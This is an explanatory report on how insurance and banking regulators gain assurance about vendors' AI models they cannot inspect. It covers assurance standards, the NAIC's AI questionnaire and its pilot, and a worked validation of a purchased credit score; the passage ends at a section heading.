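# How regulators gain assurance about third-party AI models they cannot inspect

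## Why regulators rely on other people's assessments, and what such assessments can prove

Banks, insurers, employers and other regulated firms often use AI models bought from another company to make decisions about people. That company, the vendor, usually keeps the model's code, training data and methods secret. The firm that uses the model, the deployer, is legally responsible for the decisions. A regulator (a public body with legal power to examine firms and act against them) has to judge the results of a model it cannot inspect. It looks for assurance, which means justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has examined.

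In a typical case, a home insurer buys a score for each applicant from a vendor, which computes it from past claims and other records. The insurer raises or lowers the premium based on the score, so two neighbours with identical houses may pay different prices. The insurer doesn't know the formula behind the score, and neither does the state insurance regulator, which has to decide whether the price discriminates unfairly. According to *The Shadowy Databases Used to Deny Access to Affordable Insurance* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a consumer advocacy group, US insurers paid about $3 billion in 2025 for claims histories and other information about their customers and the market, while customers could not see exactly how insurers used it.

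Some regulators do see the models. In Illinois, *215 ILCS 157/40* requires insurers that use credit-based scores to file their scoring models with the state's insurance department, and lets a third party file for them. The filing counts as a trade secret, so the regulator can hold a model that the public, and possibly the insurer, has never seen.

### Who knows what, and why disclosure often fails

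Information about the score is split among the vendor, the insurer and the regulator. The vendor has the code, the training data, the results of its own tests and the record of changes between versions. The insurer knows how it turned the score into a price and which policyholders later made claims. The regulator can gather complaints and premiums from many insurers and can make any insurer it licenses hand over records, but those records contain only what the insurer knows. Regulators have had trouble forcing vendors to disclose the rest, for several reasons.

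One is trade secrecy. Companies that develop rating tools for insurers often have to file them with the states, and they want to keep the filed material secret, as Insurance Journal described in *Big Data, AI and the Rate-Making Revolution Can Mean Intellectual Property Trouble* (2024). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, warns its members that much of what they request when they review a model is probably confidential, and that some vendors' contracts with insurers forbid public disclosure. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish this material, but a much weaker reason to keep a regulator from inspecting it confidentially, as the Illinois law shows.

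Limited legal authority is a harder obstacle. A state insurance department licenses insurers, but the company that sells them a score may fall outside its authority. In the NAIC's *Exposure Draft* (2025) of a framework for vendors, regulators ask for enough visibility into models, data and governance practices, but acknowledge that vendors will come under only "limited regulatory jurisdiction".

The regulator can press the insurer to obtain the information instead, but the insurer may have little bargaining power. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, tells insurers that they are responsible for purchased models too. It suggests that they write audit rights and cooperation with regulators into vendor contracts "where appropriate and available", which implies that insurers cannot always get these terms.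 Banks are in a similar position. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies in April 2026, accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology.

Even if vendors disclosed everything about their models, regulators would still have too few people able to review it. States can send models to reviewers on the NAIC's staff, and the NAIC (2025) has the state regulator first check a shared database to see whether someone has already reviewed the model. This shortage is common across agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed that many agencies oversee a growing number of firms and products without matching growth in resources (Recommendation 2012-7, *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, 2012).

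### Three indirect routes

The easiest substitute for inspection is to examine the deployer's governance program, meaning its written policies, assigned responsibilities, tests and records for choosing, using and monitoring models. The regulator would ask the home insurer who approved the score, what the insurer checked before buying it and what it has checked since. The main advantage is that the insurer has to answer. But this evidence covers the insurer's conduct rather than the quality of the score, which can be bad even if the insurer was careful.

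A regulator can also rely on an outsider to whom the vendor gives internal access, usually under a promise of confidentiality. The outsider may carry out an audit, an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding, or certify that a product, process or management system meets a standard. Reliance here means using the outsider's assessment in place of some or all of the regulator's own examination.

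The remaining option is to test the model's outputs without inspecting the model itself. With black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, a tester can submit invented applicants who differ in one respect and compare their scores. Outcomes analysis needs even less access. The insurer compares the scores it received two years ago, for example, with the claims that followed. The Federal Reserve recommends outcomes analysis and continuing monitoring to check whether vendor models are accurate and still fit for their purpose. Such tests can reveal a bad result without showing its cause. They cover only cases that someone has tried or whose outcomes are now known, and a score that predicts claims well may still be unlawful.

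### Assurance as a relation between three parties

Accountants have worked out in detail what it means to rely on an outside examiner. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international auditing standards, set out the general rules for assurance about matters other than historical financial information in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). That standard still covers all such assurance except on sustainability reporting, which now has its own standard, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

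Every assurance engagement under these rules has at least three parties. The responsible party is accountable for the thing being examined; for the home insurer's score, that is the vendor. The practitioner examines it and reports a conclusion. The users are those the practitioner expects to use the report, and the IAASB mentions regulators among the users who may demand one. A fourth role is engaging the practitioner, which the vendor, the regulator, a legislature or somebody else can do. The practitioner need not be an accountant, but must work under ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

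The practitioner usually examines a statement about the model. Suppose the vendor signs a declaration that its score is equally accurate for older and younger applicants. This declaration is an attestation by the responsible party. It gives no assurance on its own, because only the vendor has examined the evidence. The IAASB calls the work an attestation engagement when a practitioner tests the declaration and reports on it, and a direct engagement when the practitioner measures the score's accuracy themselves. Some commissioned work is not assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, for example, the practitioner carries out steps that the client and others have chosen and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion.

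Every conclusion depends on criteria, the benchmarks the practitioner measures against. They have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and users must be able to find out what they are. In an example from the IAASB, one assessor measures customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved and another by counting repeat purchases, so they arrive at different measurements of the same business. Fairness in a score is at least as hard to measure consistently. An auditor who asks whether the score predicts claims equally well for two groups may pass a model that an auditor comparing the groups' average scores would fail.

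Secrecy can also prevent a practitioner from reaching a conclusion. If the client's limits on the work would have this effect, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires the engagement. If the obstacle appears after the practitioner has accepted, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, withhold it or withdraw. Under these rules, a vendor that shows its auditor only a technical summary should have trouble getting an unqualified report on how the model behaves.

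Reports also differ in how much assurance they give. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the vendor's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and does less work, relying more on questions to staff and using fewer tests and smaller samples. The practitioner then concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The report must warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from just more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so a regulator that receives a limited assurance report needs to read the summary of the work done as well as the conclusion.

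### What a pass is worth

The IAASB says that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to a number. But it divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into parts, which allows some arithmetic. The first part, which exists before the practitioner starts work, is the risk that the statement contains an error the firm's own controls did not catch. The second, detection risk, is the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss such an error.

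Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. The probability that a model is sound, given that it passed an audit, is

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the models on a market are sound and that auditors pass 95% of these. A lax auditor also passes 60% of the unsound models, and a strict auditor passes 10%. The counts for 1,000 models are as follows.

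| | Lax auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass, of 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Unsound models that pass, of 200 | 120 | 20 |
| All models that pass | 880 | 780 |
| Share of passed models that are sound | 86% | 97% |
| Share of failed models that are unsound | 67% | 82% |

Before any audit, the regulator could be 80% confident that a random model was sound. A pass from the lax auditor raises that to about 86%, a small gain for the price of an audit. A pass from the strict one raises it to about 97%. Both auditors pass sound models at the same rate, so the whole difference comes from the false-pass rate, the share of unsound models that pass. Even if the lax auditor passed all 800 sound models, a pass from it would raise confidence only to 87%.

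A failure is informative even from the lax auditor, since two thirds of the models it rejects are unsound. A pass is no evidence of soundness when sound and unsound models pass equally often, which can happen even with an honest and skilful auditor if the criteria are irrelevant to the question. For example, a certificate for a vendor's data security will probably not help a regulator tell whether an insurer's score is unfair to some applicants, because fair and unfair scores are about equally likely to be stored on secure servers.

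Another assessment adds little assurance if it is likely to repeat the mistakes of earlier ones. Two lax auditors whose mistakes were independent would together raise confidence to about 91%. But if both worked from the same vendor-selected documents, they would tend to miss the same faults.

Regulators seldom know the false-pass rate, and they cannot infer it from the proportion of models that pass. In the table, 88% passed in one column and 78% in the other, but a regulator who saw only the 88% could not tell whether the auditor was lax or the market had better models. To find out, someone has to re-examine a sample of the models that passed or wait for failures to appear.

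### Six conditions for reliance

Since the rate is hard to observe, regulators have to look at what drives it. Two existing tests help.

The first comes from financial auditing, where auditors face the regulator's problem on a smaller scale. To check a company's accounts, an auditor may need the opinion of an actuary or a property valuer, in a field the auditor has not mastered. ISA 620, which the IAASB (2026) amended in January, requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work, and then evaluate the work itself, including its methods, assumptions and source data. The amount of checking depends on the risk and on how much the audit relies on the expert. For audits of periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, a new paragraph forbids the auditor to use an expert who lacks competence, or whose objectivity is under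 a threat that no safeguard can reduce to an acceptable level. The board's staff explain in the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) that the older text only presumed the ban, and that the board spelled it out partly to limit exceptions and differing interpretations.

ACUS wrote Recommendation 2012-7 for regulators. US agencies already used private assessors for imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment, and the regulated firms generally chose and paid the assessors. ACUS advises agencies to compare such a program with direct inspection before adopting it, and to ask whether they have the capacity to oversee the assessors. The program needs more rigor and independence where a breach of the rules could do serious harm. The agency delegates technical tasks but remains responsible for the result.

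Together with ISAE 3000, these texts supply most of what a regulator should check before it relies on an assessment:

1. The assessor is competent. A purchased score calls for skill in auditing and in statistics, and the IAASB expects the person in charge of an engagement to have both assurance skills and enough knowledge of the subject. Agencies can set a minimum through accreditation, the official recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent to do its work.
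2. The assessor is independent of the vendor and the deployer. ACUS suggests that assessors disclose conflicts of interest and that firms change assessors after a set number of assessments. In ISA 620 the IAASB gives the example of an expert who helped to prepare the very information under audit, a conflict that safeguards may be unable to cure.
3. The assessor had enough access to support the conclusion. For the insurer's score this might mean the code and training data, or at least the freedom to run test cases of the assessor's own choosing.
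4. The criteria are relevant to the regulator's question. A report on predictive accuracy does not settle whether a price is discriminatory.
5. The assessment covers the version now in use. An auditor's expert usually gives an opinion on a fixed set of accounts, whereas a vendor can retrain a model the week after the audit. Under ISAE 3000 the practitioner has no duty to carry out further procedures once the report is dated.
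6. Someone can find errors and act on them. ACUS proposes that agencies re-audit a number of assessments each year, test products bought off the shelf, handle complaints, and suspend or remove assessors who break the rules.

Competence, independence, access and relevant criteria all affect the false-pass rate. Version coverage is separate, because an accurate pass may apply to a model that nobody uses any more. Unless someone can find the assessors' errors, the regulator never learns how often they are wrong. The following cases each test some of these conditions, starting with American insurance regulators, who mostly examine the insurer's own program.

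## US insurance: examining the insurer's governance program

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A model bulletin is a template that a state insurance commissioner can issue, with local changes, to every insurer in the state. This one explains how existing bans on unfair trade practices and unfairly discriminatory rates apply when an insurer uses AI, and which records examiners may ask to see, but it makes no new law. By June 2026, 25 states had adopted it, according to Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer who spoke on a panel minuted by the NAIC (2026).

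The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued its version, which follows the model text, in March 2025. The office expects every insurer to keep a written program for any AI system that makes or supports a regulated decision, such as setting a price or paying a claim. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the program. It should cover each system from design or purchase to retirement, and include an inventory of predictive models, records of their development and testing, and methods for finding errors and unfair discrimination. The insurer decides how strict its controls should be, based on its own assessment of how much a system could harm customers. Having a program is no defence if a decision breaks the law, and examiners can ask about any model and its results whether or not the insurer has a program.

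The program should cover purchased systems too. The insurer should investigate the vendor and its product before relying on them, seek certain contract terms, and use the rights they give it. Examiners may ask for records of what the insurer checked before buying a system and how it has monitored the system since.

The passage on contract terms became weaker during drafting. The NAIC's July 2023 draft would have required insurers to include terms allowing them to audit the vendor and obliging the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The final text calls for such terms only "where appropriate and available", and allows a right to receive a qualified auditor's report in place of a right to audit.

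Under the July wording, a vendor that refused audits would have left a gap in the governance program of every insurer that bought from it, so all its customers would have had a reason to press for audit rights. Under the final wording, an insurer can record that the vendor refused and buy the model anyway. The softer text is defensible because a small insurer can't dictate terms to a vendor that serves the whole market, and a strict rule might have left it with no model to buy. But the softer text also means that the insurers with the least bargaining power will probably know the least about their models.

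### The questionnaire, applied to a claims model

Examiners also needed a common set of questions. An NAIC working group drafted one, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Regulators do not have to use it. In *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025), Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, described it as part of the effort to understand what companies are doing and "what controls are in place". Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, scheduled for public comment in September 2026, has four exhibits. Regulators can add them to a market conduct examination, which covers how an insurer treats customers, or to a financial examination, which covers whether the insurer is financially sound.

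To see what the exhibits can show, suppose a car insurer pays a vendor for a claims-triage model. The insurer sends the vendor each claim form, photographs of the damage and the customer's past claims, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. If a claim scores below 30, the insurer pays it within two days. If it scores above 70, the insurer sends it to an investigator. The vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

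In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in 13 business areas. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers or could have a material financial impact, and sorts them by type: generalized linear models (a long-established family of statistical formulas), generative or agentic models, and everything else. The regulator can also request an inventory that rates each model's risk before any controls are applied. If the insurer uses little AI, or uses it only in low-risk ways, the regulator can stop there.

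The car insurer can report one system, used in claims, that directly affects consumers. This is true even though investigators make the final decision on flagged claims, because the definition covers systems that advise a human as well as those that act alone. But the insurer may not know how many models the system contains. The vendor could be using one to estimate damage from the photographs and another to look for fraud.

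Exhibit B covers the written program. The insurer submits the program and either answers in prose or fills in a checklist, citing the document and page that deals with each item. Several questions are about how the insurer chooses vendors, monitors and tests their systems, and oversees AI used by outside professionals such as actuaries. The insurer can answer all of these without the vendors' help because they are about its own conduct.

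However, the regulator asks whether someone independent of the developers tested the models built in-house, but for vendor models it asks only what validation and testing took place. The car insurer could answer by describing the vendor's own tests, which would give the regulator the vendor's claim about its product and no independent evidence for it.

In Exhibit C, the insurer provides 15 items about each model it considers high-risk under its own criteria. If the car insurer rated its triage model as moderate because a person reviews every flagged claim, the model might be left out. The regulator can guard against that by first asking for the inventory, where the insurer rates each model's risk as it would be without human review.

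In Exhibit D, the insurer states how the model uses each of 25 kinds of data, from aerial imagery to weather, and whether the data came from inside the company or from a named supplier. The table shows how much of the exhibit the car insurer could complete for its triage model.

| Question | What the insurer can answer alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of models (A) | One system, used in claims | How many models it contains, and their types |
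| Choice and oversight of vendors (B) | All of it | Nothing |
| Version and implementation date (C) | The version it was told about and the day it went live | Any later changes |
| Limitations (C) | Claims the model has handled badly so far | Kinds of claim that were rare in the training data |
| Testing and monitoring (C) | Results on its own claims | Tests before release |
| Data used (D) | The data it sends | The training data, and anything the vendor adds |

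A completed form would not show some of what the insurer doesn't know. The instructions for Exhibit D tell the insurer to leave a row blank if the model does not use that kind of data. The form has no box for saying that the insurer doesn't know whether the vendor trained its model on, say, criminal convictions, and a blank row suggests that it did not. The row for risk scores can leave out even more. If the triage model uses a fraud score from a second vendor, that score is the output of another model with its own inputs, which the car insurer is even less likely to know.

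The dates in Exhibit C have a similar weakness. The insurer gives the version number and the dates it began using the model and last tested it, but the form has no space for the date of the vendor's latest update, so the regulator cannot be sure that the test covers the version in use. Regulators may customise the exhibits, so they could easily fix both problems by accepting "unknown" as an answer and asking when the vendor last changed the model.

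Regulators could learn more by comparing the completed forms than by reading each one separately. In Exhibit C, the insurer names the vendor and lists any regulatory action against itself over the model. The car insurer probably doesn't know whether another insurer has faced regulatory action over the same product, but a regulator who collects forms from many insurers can find out.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

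Twelve states, including California, Florida and Wisconsin, began trying out the questionnaire in March 2026. Some attached it to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate survey. Each state could change or add questions. By the start of June, some states were reviewing answers to Exhibits A and B, and at least one had moved on to Exhibit C. Others had sent nothing because they were waiting for an examination to start. Staff from the 12 states held weekly calls and took training in data science, compliance and governance. They also coordinated their requests to insurers in the same group to avoid asking the same company twice.

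The regulators who ran the pilot were pleased with it. Coral Manning of Wisconsin said in June that the tool had let states tailor their questions to individual companies. In August, Nicole Crockett of Florida credited the states' close collaboration, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Both comments are about the process, and no state reported at either meeting that the answers had led it to a faulty model. Regulators treat the answers as confidential and might not discuss a finding in public, so the main question about the pilot, whether the answers were useful, remains open.

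The companies could respond to a survey until the end of September. Most of the detailed public criticism came from their trade associations, which had objected before the pilot began. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were heavily criticising the project. In June 2026, Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked for clearer definitions and a narrower scope.

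The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the life insurance industry's assets, sent the longest list of objections in July. It wanted to exclude traditional formulas, including generalized linear models. The ACLI argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already oversee them in other ways, so reporting them would add a lot of work for little benefit. It cited an analysis by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) that found the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from the models' structure.

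The NAIC kept linear models in version 5.0, explaining that they too can discriminate unfairly and need controls. It gave them separate columns in Exhibit A so that a regulator can decide not to examine them further. The regulators have the better argument. If the risk lies in governance, it is sensible to look for it by reviewing governance. A linear model is also transparent only to people who can see its formula, so when a vendor keeps the formula secret, the insurer may understand the model no better than it would a neural network.

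The ACLI also wanted to delete Exhibit D, which it called burdensome and of limited value. The exhibit also overlapped with the NAIC's other work on third-party data. The working group kept it, removed a repetitive column and told regulators they could adapt the list to the type of insurance. Without Exhibit D, the standard questions would no longer cover who supplied the data for a model. The ACLI's fallback, to limit the exhibit to high-risk systems, would save work but give more weight to the insurer's own risk ratings.

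Regulators gave way on other points. The ACLI had complained about repeated requests from different states, and version 5.0 lets a regulator accept answers already given to another state if they are still current. The term "material financial impact" had confused companies, so the regulator must now either set a threshold or ask the insurer to disclose its own. The ACLI had also asked the NAIC to remove or narrow the row for "producer services", arguing that insurers often cannot see or control the AI that insurance agents use. Version 5.0 omits that row. The same argument is weaker for a vendor's model, because the insurer chose the model and uses it in its own decisions.

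One dispute was about the questionnaire's purpose. The ACLI asked the NAIC to mark which parts belong to market conduct examinations and which to financial ones, because the two kinds of examination rest on different legal powers. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer on the June panel, had heard from companies that some questions meant for financial examinations seemed to be about consumer protection. The NAIC kept a single document and relied on its existing examination handbooks to determine which companies receive which questions.

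The working group planned to revise the supplement twice more and vote on version 7.0 at the national meeting in mid-November 2026, but whether it did so is unconfirmed. As of early December, the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index* had no entry for the supplement, though it showed that another working group had used the November meeting to reopen comments on a proposed framework for vendors.

States do not have to wait for the vote, because the NAIC's pilot plan (2026) left them free to take other action on AI. California has started surveying insurers about their AI use, governance and vendors, with answers due on December 30 (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). The state's insurance department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards or guidance.

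### From a good program to a good model

A regulator who reads a good program and concludes that the triage model is sound is assuming that staff follow the program, that their checks can detect faults in a model they cannot inspect, and that when they find a fault, the insurer will stop using the model or correct for it. The documents in Exhibit B are mostly evidence of what staff are supposed to do.

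Suppose, for illustration, that 100 insurers have good written programs, and that 80 of them have chosen a sound model and 20 an unsound one. Half of the programs in each group work in practice, and a working program catches half of the unsound models, which the insurer then drops. Five of the 20 unsound models are dropped, so 15 of the 95 models still in use are unsound. A regulator who has seen only the documents can therefore be 84% confident that a model still in use is sound, slightly more than the 80% before any were dropped.

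If the regulator can tell which programs work, the figure for those insurers rises to 89% (40 sound models and 5 unsound ones). If a working program caught nine in ten unsound models instead of half, the figure would rise to 98%. Knowing that the controls operate helps, but in this example it helps more if they are good at finding faults. How well they find faults in a vendor's model depends heavily on what the vendor lets the insurer see and test.

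In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, described to the NAIC's working group what evidence of working controls might look like. He stressed that his talk did not change how AM Best rates companies. Two insurers can have the same policy, he said, and govern their models very differently in practice. He would look for signs that monitoring leads to action, such as changing a threshold, restricting a model's use or adding human review when the model's performance drifts. He regarded a dashboard that never leads to change as weak evidence.

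Imsirovic named four areas in which a company should have more to show than a policy:

- Its inventory should make clear which decisions each system affects and how much the system can do on its own.
- Its validation records should cover the tests and approvals before launch, and what the company did when monitoring later found a problem.
- It should have an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.
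- For vendor systems, it should be able to notice a change by the vendor, test the effect, and stop the system or go back to a safe version.

For the triage model, good evidence might be a log showing that the share of claims sent to investigators jumped from 6% to 11% in one week, that an employee traced the jump to a vendor update, and that the insurer went back to the old version until it had tested the new one. Such a log is harder to produce just for an examination than a policy document is, and it shows that the control worked at least once. But it gives little evidence about faults the insurer doesn't monitor. If the model had always sent too many claims from one neighbourhood to investigators, there would have been no jump.

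Insurers seem to have little such evidence ready. When Ommen asked whether written procedures were starting to appear, Imsirovic said he had not seen much documentation and that most of what he learned came from conversations. He said the most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop. This is one analyst's impression, because AM Best has no formal process for gathering this information, but he discusses the subject with many insurers.

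Human review of a model's results is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Imsirovic said that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question a result. An investigator who sees only a score of 82 and has 40 other files to review has little basis for overruling the model. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, told the June meeting that accountability can be so divided among business units and vendors that nobody knows enough about a system to solve a customer's problem.

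Imsirovic assessed an insurer's dependence on a vendor by visibility, control and portability. An insurer has visibility if it understands how the system behaves, and control if it can test and challenge the system, hears about important changes and can intervene. Portability is how easily it could replace the tool once its work depends on it. The car insurer has some visibility, since it can compare scores with what investigators later found. Its control depends largely on its contract, and Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be much harder to obtain than the controls an insurer sets up itself. Even a clear right to stop using the model may be of little use if replacing it would take a year.

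A review of one insurer's program also misses market-wide risk. Many insurers may depend on the same vendor, data source or cloud provider, and each sees only its own dependence. If 30 insurers use the same triage model, a single fault affects customers of all 30, even if all 30 programs are well run. The insurers' evidence also overlaps if they all rely on the same test report from the vendor.

Imsirovic gave another reason to examine how an insurer uses a model, as well as the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran models through simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer can therefore change an AI agent's risk by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions, even if the version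 number stays the same. This matters less for the triage model, which only returns a score, than for a system that can issue payments. Most of the agents Imsirovic sees at insurers are still early pilots in low-stakes roles.

### When a vendor withholds information

The NAIC bulletin lists the contract terms an insurer should seek, but gives no specific instructions for an insurer whose vendor refuses them. New York and the European authority go somewhat further.

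The New York State Department of Financial Services' Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) also asks for audit and cooperation terms "where appropriate and available". But it does not let an insurer rely solely on a vendor's claim that a product does not discriminate. The insurer should not use an AI system in underwriting or pricing unless its own assessment establishes that the result is not unfairly or unlawfully discriminatory. The insurer also cannot use the vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a vague explanation to a customer it has turned down or charged more. The letter covers only underwriting and pricing, so it would apply to the home insurer's score described earlier but not to the triage model.

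EIOPA addressed its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (August 2025) to the national authorities that supervise insurers in the European Union. The Opinion, too, holds insurers responsible for systems they buy. If a provider withholds information, for instance to protect its intellectual property, EIOPA expects the insurer to seek assurance by other means, such as contract clauses, outside audits and its own testing.

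Some of these substitutes need more cooperation from the vendor than others. A vendor that won't share its documentation may also refuse an audit clause, and an outside auditor needs the vendor's permission to see anything internal. Testing the model on the insurer's own past cases needs the least cooperation. New York's approach is therefore more demanding when a vendor refuses everything else, because an insurer there should not use a pricing model unless its own assessment establishes that the model is lawful.

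## US banking: validating a vendor's model without its code

US bank regulators have long expected banks to test the models they buy. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13.

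Both texts call for validation, which means checking that a model is soundly designed and performs as expected for its intended use. Lenders are well placed to do this because they learn within a year or two which borrowers stopped paying. A bank can therefore compare a purchased credit score with actual repayment, even if it never sees the formula.

### What the regulators kept and dropped

In 2011 the regulators warned that vendors' models "may not allow full access to computer coding and implementation details", but they still expected banks to obtain information about the data behind the models. When they replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 text in 2026, they acknowledged that a bank might lack access to a model's "underlying code, data, or methodology". They also removed most of their expectations about what vendors should supply.

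| Expectation in 2011 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The bank validates the models it buys | Kept; staff or outsiders may do it |
| The bank monitors the model and compares its outputs with outcomes | Kept, without the instruction to use the bank's own outcomes |
| The bank documents and justifies any customisation | Kept |
| The bank requires evidence from the vendor on design and intended use | Softened: the bank develops "an understanding" of the model |
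| The bank checks that the development data resemble its own customers | Softened: the understanding should cover development data |
| The vendor supplies test results and states the model's limitations | Dropped |
| The vendor monitors performance and tells its clients the results | Dropped |
| Without the code, the bank relies more on sensitivity tests and benchmarking | Dropped for vendor models; benchmarking remains a general option |
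| The bank has a process for selecting vendor models | Dropped |
| The bank keeps knowledge in-house and plans for losing the vendor | Dropped |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for vendor models among the main changes. This change may matter most when banks negotiate with vendors. A bank could once tell a vendor that its examiners expected to see test results, but now it has to ask for them without citing that expectation. Insurers lost a similar bargaining point when the NAIC softened its wording on audit rights.

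Separate guidance from 2023 on third-party relationships still covers some of these issues, including how a bank should manage each stage of dealing with a vendor. The agencies plan to replace that too. They consider the 2023 text overly detailed, but banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives December 16 as the deadline for comments.

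### Testing a purchased credit score

The 2011 text is no longer in force, but it describes the methods for testing a closed model in much more detail than its successor does. To see how these methods work together, suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets buys a credit score for personal loans. The vendor sorts applicants into bands and predicts what share of each band will default within 12 months.

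The bank starts with the vendor's development evidence: what the score predicts, which loans the vendor used to build it, how the vendor tested it and where it works badly. The bank mainly needs to know whether those loans resemble its own. In this example, the vendor gives the number of loans and the years they cover, but not the mix of borrowers. The regulators warned in 2011 that a developer is an important source of information about a model but cannot be the only one.

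The bank then does outcomes analysis. It counts the defaults among 20,000 loans that it made at least a year ago and that the vendor did not use to build the score.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 and above | 5,000 | 25 (0.5%) | 23 (0.5%) |
| 720–759 | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 54 (1.1%) |
| 680–719 | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 84 (2.1%) |
| 640–679 | 4,000 | 160 (4.0%) | 248 (6.2%) |
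| 600–639 | 2,000 | 160 (8.0%) | 151 (7.6%) |
| All | 20,000 | 475 (2.4%) | 560 (2.8%) |

Four bands look fine. In the 640–679 band, 88 more borrowers defaulted than the vendor predicted. If the true rate were 4% and borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) would be

$$\sqrt{4{,}000\times 0.04\times 0.96}\approx 12.4$$

The gap is about seven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A recession is also an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have raised defaults in the neighbouring bands. If each default costs the bank $6,000, the error cost about $528,000.

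The score still ranks the bands correctly, since each lower band has a higher default rate than the one above. A validator who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem and passed the model, which is why the 2011 guidance called for a range of tests.

The bank then looks for what the extra defaulters have in common. Of the 4,000 borrowers in the band, 1,200 had credit histories shorter than two years, and 132 of them (11%) defaulted. Among the other 2,800, 116 (4.1%) defaulted, almost exactly as predicted, so the extra defaults are confined to borrowers with short histories.

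In benchmarking, the bank compares the purchased score with a second model, a simple formula built from its own older loans using income, debt, missed payments and length of credit history. For the 640–679 band, the formula predicts a default rate of 10% for borrowers with short histories and 4.1% for the rest, close to the actual rates. This suggests that the purchased score gives too little weight to length of history. If the two models had agreed, the bank would have learned less, because they could share an error. The 2011 text warns that a good match can give a bank a false degree of comfort.

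If the vendor lets the bank submit altered files, the bank can check the suspicion directly with sensitivity tests. The bank takes 500 applicants with ten-year histories, shortens the histories to one year and changes nothing else. The average score falls by 3 points. Adding one missed payment lowers it by 45 points. Length of history evidently has little effect on the score, although some altered files describe people who could hardly exist, such as a borrower with a one-year history and a seven-year-old mortgage.

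The bank still doesn't know the cause. The vendor may have left the variable out, or may have had too few borrowers with short histories to learn from. But the bank knows enough to send applicants with short histories in this band to a loan officer, or to replace the predicted 4% with 11% when it sets the interest rate. The regulators call the second adjustment an overlay. Under the 2011 text, a bank that found significant deficiencies was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

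When the vendor releases a new version, the bank can score the same 20,000 applicants with both versions and compare each with the known defaults. This is quick, but it may overstate the new version's accuracy if the vendor built it using loans from the same period. For new loans, the bank has to wait a year for full results, but it can watch for early signs such as missed first payments. To catch unannounced changes, it can resubmit a fixed set of test files every week and check whether any score differs.

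These tests have limits even when the bank does them well. The bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, and it may have too few borrowers of rare kinds to test the model on them.

### What examiners see, and effective challenge

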